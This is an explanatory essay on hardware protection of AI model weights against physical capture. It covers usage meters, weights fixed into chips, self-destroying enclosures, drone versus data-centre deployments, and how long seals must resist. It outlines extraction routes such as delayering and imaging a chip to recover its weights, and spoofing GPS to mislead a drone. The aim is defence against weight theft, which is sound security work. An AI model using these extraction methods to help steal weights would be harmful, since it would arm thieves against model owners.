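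A meter can put an upper limit on the damage. Suppose the machine produces 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, per second. With 24 hours of permission left, a captor can obtain at most

5,000 × 86,400 = 432 million tokens

This is probably far too little to reproduce everything a large model can do, but it might be plenty to reproduce one narrow skill, especially if the captor already has a good model to train. The owner could reduce the total by licensing only as much work as the site normally needs.

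### Weights built into the chip

The chip company Taalas builds a model's weights permanently into the chip during manufacture, so they cannot be zeroized. The chip does not have to fetch the weights from a separate memory, which should save time and energy. Using less energy would also keep the chip cooler, making it easier to seal in an enclosure.

But the owner of such a chip has nothing to erase, because the weights are built into its physical structure and aren't encrypted with a key that could be destroyed. None of the three proposals considers this design, so the rest of this paragraph is inferred from how chips work. A captor could remove the chip's layers one at a time, photograph them under a microscope and work out the weights from the pattern. This would be laborious for billions of weights, but the pattern is repetitive, so software could automate most of it.

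Disabling the chip might not protect the weights either. Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways for an enclosure to destroy an accelerator, such as a high-voltage surge from capacitors. A surge can ruin the transistors but leave most of the pattern visible. Nanothermite, which burns intensely when a small electric pulse ignites it, would do more damage if it covered the whole chip. Glass-backed chips of the kind DARPA funded could shatter, but large fragments might still be readable.

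Weights built permanently into a chip therefore make most sense for models that are already public, because a captor gains only a working chip. A designer could also build a public model into the chip and keep the owner's secret adjustments in ordinary memory, which the device can erase.

### A data centre or a drone

All three proposals are meant mainly for data centres. An army that puts a model in a vehicle or a drone has a different and in some ways easier problem. The drone figures below are assumptions.

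| | Guarded data centre | Vehicle or drone |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | 1 TB | 16 GB |
| Heat | About 86 kilowatts per rack | 60 watts |
| Time to overwrite the model in memory | 0.02 seconds on 16 GPUs | 0.16 seconds at 100 GB per second |
| Help after an alarm | Guards within minutes | Perhaps none |
| Communications | Usually cable | Radio, which an enemy can jam |
| Time the captor has | Minutes, unless the whole site falls | Months or years |

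A closed metal case can shed 60 watts of heat without air vents, so a designer could surround a drone's computer with a continuous mesh. The crew can also load a single-mission key before take-off into memory that needs constant power. The key expires an hour or two after the planned landing.

A crash is also a much clearer signal than anything that happens in a server room. A drone on the ground in the wrong place has little further use for its model, so its owner loses almost nothing if the drone erases the key at once. But the drone's computer has to detect that it is in the wrong place. If Iran did land the RQ-170 by sending false GPS signals, a drone that relied on GPS would have calculated that it was at its home base.

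After that, the drone's enclosure has to withstand laboratory attacks with no guards coming to stop them. The enemy may also capture many identical drones, whereas few captors will ever seize a second data centre. The owner can limit the loss by putting a smaller, less valuable model on the drone.

A data centre could also be captured if an army overran it or the host government seized it. Its staff would probably have some warning, and they could do most of what is needed to protect the weights by destroying the keys, clearing the accelerators' memory and switching off the power. This would be much quicker than what the crew of the Pueblo had to do, provided that no spare key is in the building.

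### How long would an enclosure have to hold?

One reason for optimism is that the best existing security modules have no publicly known physical break. The secure weight module would also have far less software to attack than a GPU server, and erasing even a very large model takes a fraction of a second. Cooling and repairs are difficult, but these are ordinary engineering problems that money and time may solve.

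Optimists can also argue that the enclosure does not have to hold forever. Petrie and Aarne say that a flexHEG system only needs to make cheating not worthwhile. For weights, this resembles the reasoning behind the Pentagon's anti-tamper program. If a captor needs three years to extract a model, and anyone can download a better one by then, the enclosure has held for long enough.

The doubters' best argument is that a captor needs to succeed only once. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers who want to avoid discovery from those who don't care about it, and a captor plainly doesn't care. Inspections and the fear of getting caught would make a treaty easier to enforce, but they have no effect on a captor.

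Weights may also stay valuable for longer, or matter sooner, than the optimists expect. The SL5 draft mainly addresses models that could automate AI research. A state that stole one might use it to build a successor to it within months, and the age of the stolen copy would then no longer matter. An enclosure that delayed such a state by a year could still be very valuable, but estimates of how long a sealed accelerator would resist a state laboratory will remain guesses until somebody builds one and lets a well-funded team try to open it.
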